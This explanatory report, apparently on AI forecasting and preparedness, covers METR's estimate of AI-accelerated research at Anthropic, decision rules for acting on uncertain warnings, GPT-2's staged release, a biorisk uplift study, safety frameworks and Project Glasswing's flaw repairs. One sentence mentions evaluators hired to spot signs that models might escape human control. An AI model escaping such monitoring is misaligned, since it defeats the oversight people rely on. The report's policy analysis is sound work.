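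Forecasters can check a benchmark score within months, and the best-known scorecards mostly cover these scores and dates of first achievement. In one forecast of use, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median expert answered 18%. Nobody can score that answer for several years. Use also needs a careful definition, because counting weekly users gives a much higher figure than counting daily ones. Until forecasts of common use have a track record, it is hard to say whether experts who underestimated the speed of benchmark progress also underestimate the speed of adoption, or overestimate it.

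### Does faster development shorten the lead time?

On 5 November 2026, METR published findings suggesting that AI development was speeding up, after working with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR's overall estimate was that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

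METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

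The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't verify much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

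Five days later, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group calculated that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even its most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters involved now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI. They wrote the update quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors.

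Much of this change depends on an uncertain estimate of the speed-up. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, its contribution is 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, which would have surprised few people. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters are right to expect faster progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

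In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the benchmarks behind such forecasts. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, which show it completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. His evidence and METR's may both be right, because a company's models can improve twice as fast on well-defined tasks while improving more slowly on messy work.

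Even if the acceleration is real, its effect on lead time depends on who speeds up. Suppose open-weight developers are six months behind a leading company. If everyone's progress doubles in speed, they will match today's best model in three months. If only the leader speeds up, they will still need six months. After a year, the leader will have made two years' progress at the old rate while the open-weight developers have made one, so they will need 18 months to match the leader's best model at that point. METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings don't show which case is closer to the truth.

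If time horizons doubled more quickly, dependable performance would arrive sooner, but a hospital would still need as long to prepare for a new system. Faster development therefore threatens lead time most where a capability can spread without organisations having to change, as with automated attacks on poorly protected systems. For slow-moving institutions, the problem is that the technology advances further while they are adopting it. If a hospital takes three years to adopt a system and progress has doubled in speed, the technology will advance as much in that time as it previously would have in six years.

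Outsiders may also start preparing late because they don't see the newest models. The acceleration was clearest in models Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. A published estimate that left out the newest of these models had put the speed-up at 1.7 instead of 1.9.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk, but even people with full access to the data disagree about when its models reached it. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already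 crossed the threshold. The public learned of this disagreement 16 weeks after 15 July. If progress had been twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks would have brought as much progress as more than seven months at the old pace.

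## How sure must one be before acting on a warning?

People with access to the same data disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Most warnings about AI leave at least that much room for doubt, so whoever receives one may prepare for something that never happens (a false alarm) or fail to prepare for something that does (a miss). Demanding stronger evidence before acting reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the right standard depends on how much harm each error would do.

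### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this problem. Suppose an event has probability p, and preparing for it costs C but avoids a loss of L if it happens. Someone who does not prepare loses pL on average, so preparing is worthwhile when pL > C, or

p > C/L.

The meteorologists Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of someone whose precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss. That person should act whenever the probability of that loss exceeds 10%, even though most of the precautions may prove unnecessary.

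An online marketplace learns that an AI agent can open seller accounts and list products by itself. The figures in this example are invented. If spammers used such agents on a large scale within a year, the flood of listings would cost the marketplace $30 million. For $2 million, it could check new sellers, limit their listings and hire moderators, which would prevent $20 million of the damage. L is the $20 million that preparing avoids, not the full $30 million, so the marketplace should prepare if the probability of a flood exceeds $2 million divided by $20 million, or 10%.

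That probability is not the same as the probability that an agent can do the task. A best-case test may show that it can, but spammers must also find the method cheap enough and choose to use it. Suppose the marketplace puts the probability of a flood at 5% and then pays for a test. It expects the agent to pass with 80% probability if a flood is coming, and with 20% probability if not. If the agent passes, the probability of a flood rises to

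(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%,

and the simple rule favours preparing. If the agent fails, the probability drops to 1.3%.

Without the test, the marketplace would not prepare, and its avoidable losses would average $1 million. With the test, it has a 23% chance of spending $2 million on preparations and a 1% chance of losing $20 million in a flood that the test missed, for an average cost of $660,000. The test is therefore worth up to $340,000 to this one company, while CRUX's App Store run cost about $1,000. But if the marketplace had put the probability of a flood at 50% before the test, it would have had reason to prepare even if the AI had failed, because the probability would still have been 20%. It should then have prepared without paying for the test.

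The rule is only as reliable as its estimates. If the avoidable loss could be between $10 million and $40 million, the threshold could be between 20% and 5%, so a probability of 17% might or might not justify acting. The rule helps least with possible catastrophes, because a large enough loss makes the threshold so low that the decision depends on whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, which nobody can estimate from a few tests.

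### Preparing in stages

The marketplace could also wait for better evidence. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the rule to an organiser who can cancel Saturday's event cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's forecast and pay more to cancel then. Let C₂ be the cost of acting now and C₁ the higher cost of acting after the next forecast. Let q be the probability that the next forecast will justify acting, and r the probability that the bad outcome happens anyway if it does not. Acting now is better when

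C₂ < qC₁ + (1 − q)rL.

Suppose the agent passed the marketplace's test, so the probability of a flood is 17%. A second test in six months will either raise it to 50% or lower it to 2%, and no flood will start before then. Preparing in a hurry after the second test would cost $3 million. The two results must average 17%, so the worse one has a probability of about 32%. Waiting therefore costs an average of 0.32 × $3 million + 0.68 × 0.02 × $20 million, or about $1.2 million, compared with $2 million for preparing now. The marketplace should wait, even though 17% is above the simple threshold. It should prepare immediately only if the probability of the worse result is above about 62%.

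A cheap first stage can do better still. The marketplace could spend $200,000 now to write the new rules and build the listing limits without switching them on. If that cut the later cost from $3 million to $2 million, it would save $320,000 on average.

Preparations that people can undo also require less certainty. If the marketplace could recover an amount R when no flood came, for example by moving the new moderators to other work, it should prepare when

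p > (C − R) / (L − R).

If it could recover $1.5 million of its $2 million, the threshold would fall from 10% to 2.7%.

Waiting becomes dangerous when preparation takes longer than the lead time. Let s be the probability of finishing before the flood, and assume that unfinished preparations prevent none of the loss. The threshold is then C/(sL). Suppose the preparations take 18 months. At first the evidence is weak, with p at 15%, but the marketplace has a 90% chance of finishing in time. Preparing costs $2 million and avoids an average loss of $2.7 million. A year later p has risen to 60%, but the chance of finishing in time has fallen to 10%. The same preparations now avoid an average loss of only $1.2 million, which is less than they cost. The marketplace would need a faster, cruder measure, such as a pause on new accounts.

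### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), suggested that early-warning systems could ease the dilemma. Some of these systems trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require developers to show evidence of safety before releasing a model. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because a developer could release the model under the first kind of system but not under the second.

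*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, accepts that early measures are more likely to be counterproductive because they rest on limited evidence, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. It proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence. This approach relies partly on AI progress not usually coming in large jumps, so that signs of a deferred risk should appear before the risk becomes serious. But the paper also acknowledges that progress may accelerate, which would leave less time between those signs and the harm.

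In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They note that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. The comparison is imperfect, because there was already strong evidence by the 1960s that smoking caused cancer, while the evidence on many AI risks is thin. But their main recommendation, that regulators begin by making it easier to identify and study risks, doesn't depend on the comparison. Like the marketplace's test, this first step takes few resources and can improve a later decision that takes more.

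### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this staged release as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

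*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored online forums and saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, but found few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI could not observe skilled criminals or government agencies this way, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

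GPT-2 did have the feared capability under favourable conditions. Researchers at Cornell University had it continue a *New York Times* article 20 times and picked the three or four most readable results. Readers found the selected texts from the two largest versions about as credible as real *Times* articles. The quality varied much more when nobody selected the results, and Solaiman and colleagues thought producing convincing messages consistently still required a lot of human oversight. A spammer would therefore have gained less from GPT-2 than its best samples suggested.

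Withholding GPT-2 did not keep the capability scarce for long. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, and a group of students at Brown University independently reproduced it. Leahy decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published theirs in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement, partly to show that reproducing the model was feasible.

People can reasonably call this a false alarm, since students could copy the model and nobody found serious harm. Defenders of the delay can reply that it may have prevented some misuse, and that the feared uses arrived with later models. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though they have little systematic data on how common it is. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that OpenAI's approach caused controversy and that others still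 recommend staged releases.

The warning looks wrong about GPT-2 and broadly right about its successors. The harmless outcome does not prove that the delay was a mistake, because something with a 10% probability usually doesn't happen. OpenAI could also end the delay whenever it chose, but could never have recalled the model after releasing it, which is a good argument for having waited even though the evidence was weak. The warning itself is harder to judge because OpenAI was unsure how to characterise the risk. There was no stated probability or agreed description of what would count as serious misuse, so each side can still claim that the episode supports its view.

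### How large an effect should count?

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) takes a more quantitative approach to biological risk. It describes a study intended as a possible "tripwire", a measurement that would signal the need for caution. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Everyone researched five tasks related to making and using a biological weapon.

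GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a ten-point scale. Neither increase was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". It noted in a footnote that the result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the company's conclusion might overstate its results.

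The correction reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. Suppose GPT-4 really raised scores by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. With 25 people in each group, a single test at the usual 5% significance level would detect it about 55% of the time. If the correction covered all 50 combinations of measure, task and group, each test would have to meet a 0.1% level, and the chance of detecting the effect would fall to about 9%. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could find only very large effects, and that in this field a miss could be far more harmful than a false alarm.

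A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how large an increase is dangerous. OpenAI treated a score of eight out of ten as concerning, but had no agreed way to estimate how much more high scores would raise the risk of an attack. The study also tested only whether people could find information. OpenAI suspected that laboratory access and practical expertise were bigger obstacles. If so, the same increase in accuracy could become more dangerous as laboratory services became easier to use. Nobody can apply the cost-loss rule to the result without a link between test scores and the probability of harm.

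Developers can partly avoid this problem by asking whether a study rules out a worrying increase, instead of whether it proves one. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. By that standard, the later laboratory trial with novices might also justify keeping safeguards, because it could not rule out a doubling of the success rate. Someone still has to decide what increase would be worrying. And because small studies rule out so little, they could keep burdensome restrictions in place indefinitely.

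### Why good warnings go unheeded

Even a well-founded warning achieves nothing if its recipients ignore it. The political scientist Richard Betts, who studied military surprises, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the information made the crucial mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed it. The evidence was usually ambiguous, and leaders interpreted it to fit their expectations. Betts doubted that reorganising the intelligence agencies could eliminate such failures.

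False alarms can make leaders even more sceptical of warnings. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its military readiness at considerable expense because war seemed possible, but no attack came. That experience made its leaders more reluctant to mobilise in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack.

Roulston and Smith (2004) quantify a similar problem in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They estimate that the villagers in Aesop's fable lose $60 worth of work each time they answer the shepherd boy's call, while a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore call for help whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers stop believing him after two or three false alarms.

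In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the share of people who act on warnings equals the forecaster's probability threshold for issuing them, so if the forecaster warns at 10%, only 10% of people act. When all forecast probabilities are equally common and acting costs a tenth of the loss it prevents (C/L = 0.1), their equations imply that warning at 10% achieves only a tenth of the savings possible if everyone complied. The best threshold is about 59%, which achieves roughly 40% of those savings. But when they assumed that confident forecasts were rare and people had little tolerance for false alarms, choosing the best threshold reduced costs by less than 5%. They also stress that nobody knows much about how false alarms affect compliance in practice.

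Forecasters who publish probabilities can avoid choosing one threshold for everyone. For AI, an evaluator might estimate the probability that a demonstrated capability will be cheap and dependable within a year. A marketplace that can add listing limits in a week and a hospital that needs three years to change its systems could then make different decisions from the same estimate.

A probability may still be too general to prompt action. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared attacks that governments had prevented with those they had not. He found that leaders tended to act when warnings were specific and they were already receptive to them, while broad warnings about a growing threat were seldom enough. A best-case test usually produces a broad warning, because it shows what an agent can do but not who will use it, when or against whom. Evaluators could make the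 result more useful by working out what it means for a particular recipient, such as how many automated accounts a marketplace's current checks would let through.

### Does publishing a result do harm?

A published best-case result could teach people how to misuse a capability, or encourage exaggerated beliefs about AI. The GPT-2 episode gives some support to the concern about misuse. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention after the announcement had prompted online discussions of misuse, but they found no sign that the people involved had the means or plans to act. The case is therefore evidence that publicity attracts interest in misuse, but not that it leads to attacks.

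Evaluators can reduce the risk by announcing what an agent did before they explain how, or by withholding the most dangerous details. Defenders often need only the result to start preparing, while attackers gain more from the method. OpenAI published the scores from its biological study but withheld the full set of tasks and the grading guide. Evaluators can also warn those affected before they publish, as Kapoor and colleagues did with Apple. Security researchers have long worked similarly, reporting software flaws privately and publishing the details after a fixed period, often 90 days.

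Withholding details prevents outsiders from checking the method. It also works only until someone else discovers or leaks them. Students took six months to publish a model like GPT-2. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Private notice is therefore most useful when the recipient can fix the problem within weeks. If the necessary changes take years, a short delay in publishing offers little protection, and a long one keeps other affected organisations from starting their own changes.

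Hype depends less on delay than on whether evaluators report the cost, failed attempts and human help behind a success. Exaggerated claims could make people slower to respond to the next warning, as false alarms do. Reassuring results need the same care, as Walsh's criticism of OpenAI's conclusion suggests.

Private notice alone makes it easy for the recipient to do nothing. If evaluators set a publication date when they give notice, the recipient has time to respond and knows that customers, competitors and regulators will soon be able to ask what it did.

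## What can governments, institutions and businesses do with the lead time?

Anyone acting on a warning needs a measure that takes effect before the capability spreads. AISI found in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If evaluators take six weeks to detect a new ability and recipients take a month to choose a response, between six weeks and four and a half months remain to carry it out. An online marketplace could limit submissions in that time. American federal courts usually need two to three years to change a procedural rule, so they would have to start before anyone had demonstrated the capability, relying on a forecast.

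### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the lead time an "adaptation buffer". It is the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and appearing in models that anyone can get. During that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can build defences.

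Toner objects to a proposal to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely, much as treaties restrict nuclear weapons. She argues that a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. A government can keep track of the few companies that can afford to train the most advanced models, but to restrict a fixed capability it would have to watch more people every year, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium.

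Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Evaluators and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting specific abilities earlier. Toner's proposals for using the time include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI into widely used security software, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She offers these as a non-expert's sketch and doesn't estimate how long each would take. The times would vary widely, since a government can buy masks within months but researchers have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades.

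In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for biological weapons had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. One measure she mentions is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers notice when a customer asks for part of a dangerous pathogen. The US government had published a screening framework in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

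She also accepts that a buffer may turn out too short. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible measures by when they interrupt harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence keeps that use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against ransomware attacks on hospitals, for example, arresting the criminals is avoidance, installing security updates is defence, and keeping backups to restore records from is remedy.

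Several imperfect measures can together provide good protection. If expected harm is the probability of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage it does, then cutting each factor by 30% reduces expected harm by 66% (1 − 0.7³). This assumes that the effect of each measure doesn't depend on the others.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how people can waste lead time even when the defence is simple. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a security update that blocked it, and the digital agency of England's National Health Service had told hospitals in March and April to install the update. WannaCry still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts. The National Audit Office found that every infected organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

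Many governments also lack a routine way to learn about AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, though public documents may leave out arrangements that exist in practice. A government could set up a reporting channel now, without knowing which capability will arrive next.

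### Promises to act at a threshold

Developers can decide in advance what they will do when a model reaches a capability threshold. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with the model delayed if the protections aren't ready. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire and would reserve such promises for protections that take a long time to prepare, such as securing a model's weights against theft by a capable government. Developers can adopt quick, cheap protections as soon as the risk becomes plausible.

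One of Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. To test for it, he suggests a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run. For example, they might have the model guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous ability, but evaluators would have no practical way left to show this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably act as though the model has it.

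There is some evidence that such promises change what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and weapons-related misuse, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It had prepared those protections beforehand, but nobody can tell whether they prevented an attack.

AI companies' written safety promises are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many policies leave major decisions open with phrases such as "may consider". The scores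 measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped develop the standard they used.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A prominent example followed in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

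One argument for this change is that a pause by one company may give society very little extra time, since OpenAI seems to have matched Mythos Preview within about two months. But the new condition removes the promise when several companies are close to the same dangerous ability, which is also when everyone else has the least time to prepare.

### What the EU and the United States require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to produce the kind of forecast needed for preparation. Under its safety and security chapter, they must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but signatories can use the code to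 show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

Companies send their estimates to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary of their safety policies only where that is necessary to deal with the risk. A hospital or a power company may therefore never see the estimated date that concerns it. Officials also need enough expertise to judge what the companies send them. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* reports that the European Commission has hired METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp, a company that stress-tests AI, to help it spot signs that models might escape human control.

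California requires large developers to publish their safety policies, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy. It isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. The possibility of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague.

Federal testing before release has relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute arranged access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after their release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and assigned it to make voluntary testing agreements with companies. The centre can evaluate a model but has no power to block its release.

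Other parts of the government have stronger powers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) links to a company statement about an export-control directive that suspended all access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted security teams. A directive like this can take effect very quickly, but it stops both attackers and defenders from using the model.

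### A head start for defenders

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

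The model soon found flaws that people had long missed. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company widened access again in October. Security teams can now apply for one of three tiers, the least restricted of which is for organisations that test safety-critical systems such as power grids.

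Governments mostly tested the model, studied its risks and helped decide who could use it. AISI measured its cyber abilities, and CyberScoop reported that governments and financial institutions were reviewing its risks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the least restricted tier.

### Did repairs keep pace with discovery?

| Source of the reports | Flaws found or reported | Repaired |
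|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's tests of Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Survey of Glasswing partners, April to July | at least 129,000 verified | not given |
| Anthropic's open-source ledger, 2 November | 37,966, many unchecked | 217 |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). CNA reports the survey results. Anthropic believes the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered. The survey didn't count repairs, so it can't show how much safer the partners became.

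The figures in the last row come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that has tracked the project since April. VulnCheck calls the result a "staggering failure", which is too strong if it means that maintainers ignored more than 37,000 known flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the programme counts every possible flaw Claude suggested as a candidate, before anybody checks it. The number of repairs is also probably too low. VulnCheck found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and Anthropic has said that it misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce.

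The trend is harder to attribute to unrecorded repairs. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 repairs. Even if nine out of ten repairs went unrecorded, maintainers would have made only about 150 in eight weeks.

People's time was the main limit. According to Anthropic, maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic also needed time to check its candidate flaws, which VulnCheck calculated in June would take about 2.4 years at the company's pace until then.

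A team that can repair 10 flaws a month will repair at most 60 in a six-month lead time, however many a model finds. If it receives 30 a month, it will end with a backlog of 120. Further discoveries help the team only in choosing which flaws to repair first. Anthropic's initial budget allowed up to 25 times as much for running the model as for donations to open-source groups. Partners can also use the model to write repairs, but volunteers still have to review them. In June the company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

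Organisations repaired flaws faster when the code was their own and they had paid staff to fix it. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product with a less capable public model repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla's result with Firefox fits the same pattern. Anthropic, which sells the models, reported both results.

In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects vulnerability reports that no person had checked. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had managed to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that outside experts assessed 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 suitable to report, 11 genuine but already known or duplicated,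 and one invalid.

By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. They had confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. This is only one project, and a rejected report can still describe a real fault that poses no threat in the way people use the program. Maintainers still have to spend time checking such reports. The service is voluntary, and Anthropic intends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

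It is also hard to tell how much danger the repairs removed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later confirm that it had the finding on a given date, but they can't judge how important an unrepaired flaw is without seeing it.

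Of the 442 catalogued flaws, VulnCheck knew of attacks using only 2. This could mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time or that the flaws were never much use to attackers. In the autumn intrusions, attackers mostly relied on weak passwords, bad configurations and known flaws, so Glasswing would have done little to stop them even if it had worked perfectly.

### Who gets the head start?

One objection is that Anthropic gave already powerful companies an advantage. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* describes the partners as getting a head start. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could help them against smaller competitors. Anthropic also gains influence and potential customers, since participants pay for the model once they use up their credits.

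Anthropic replies that the partners maintain software that many other people depend on. It estimates that a major attack on any one of most of the organisations that joined in June could affect more than 100 million people. The company also argues that it can't offer the model to everyone, because no developer has safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

The reply is convincing for shared software, because when Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including Mozilla's competitors. It is weaker for private systems, because a small bank gains little when JPMorganChase repairs its own internal software. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion.

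It is also unclear who should decide who gets access to restricted models. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such projects. That body could publish its criteria for access and hear appeals, but someone would have to create it before the next restricted model arrives.

### Changing the rules before the flood

Magazines, funders and courts have to judge what people send them. AI makes submitting something much easier, but people still have to spend time judging it. Apple changed its App Store rules when the surge in new apps was well under way, and several other institutions have had to decide how early to act.

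| Institution | Change | Timing | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine | Closed to submissions in February 2023 | During a surge | Immediate |
| Amazon's self-publishing service | Limited authors to three new titles a day in September 2023 | Before a surge, according to Amazon | Days |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Limited lead researchers to six grant applications a year from September 2025 | After the first signs | Ten weeks |
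| curl | Stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 | After a surge | Weeks |
| US federal courts | Drafted a rule on faked evidence and kept it in reserve | Before a surge | Two to three years, including the drafting |

*Clarkesworld* had received about 500 machine-written stories that month when it closed submissions. The closure lasted about three weeks, which gave its editors time to find a better way to filter stories but also shut out honest writers.

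The NIH acted while the problem was still small, after noticing that one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Only about 1.3% of applicants averaged more than six a year, so a limit at that level affects few applicants. It is also hard to evade, because an applicant needs a real identity and an institution. Amazon's limit, by contrast, allows more than 1,000 titles a year, and a spammer might open several accounts.

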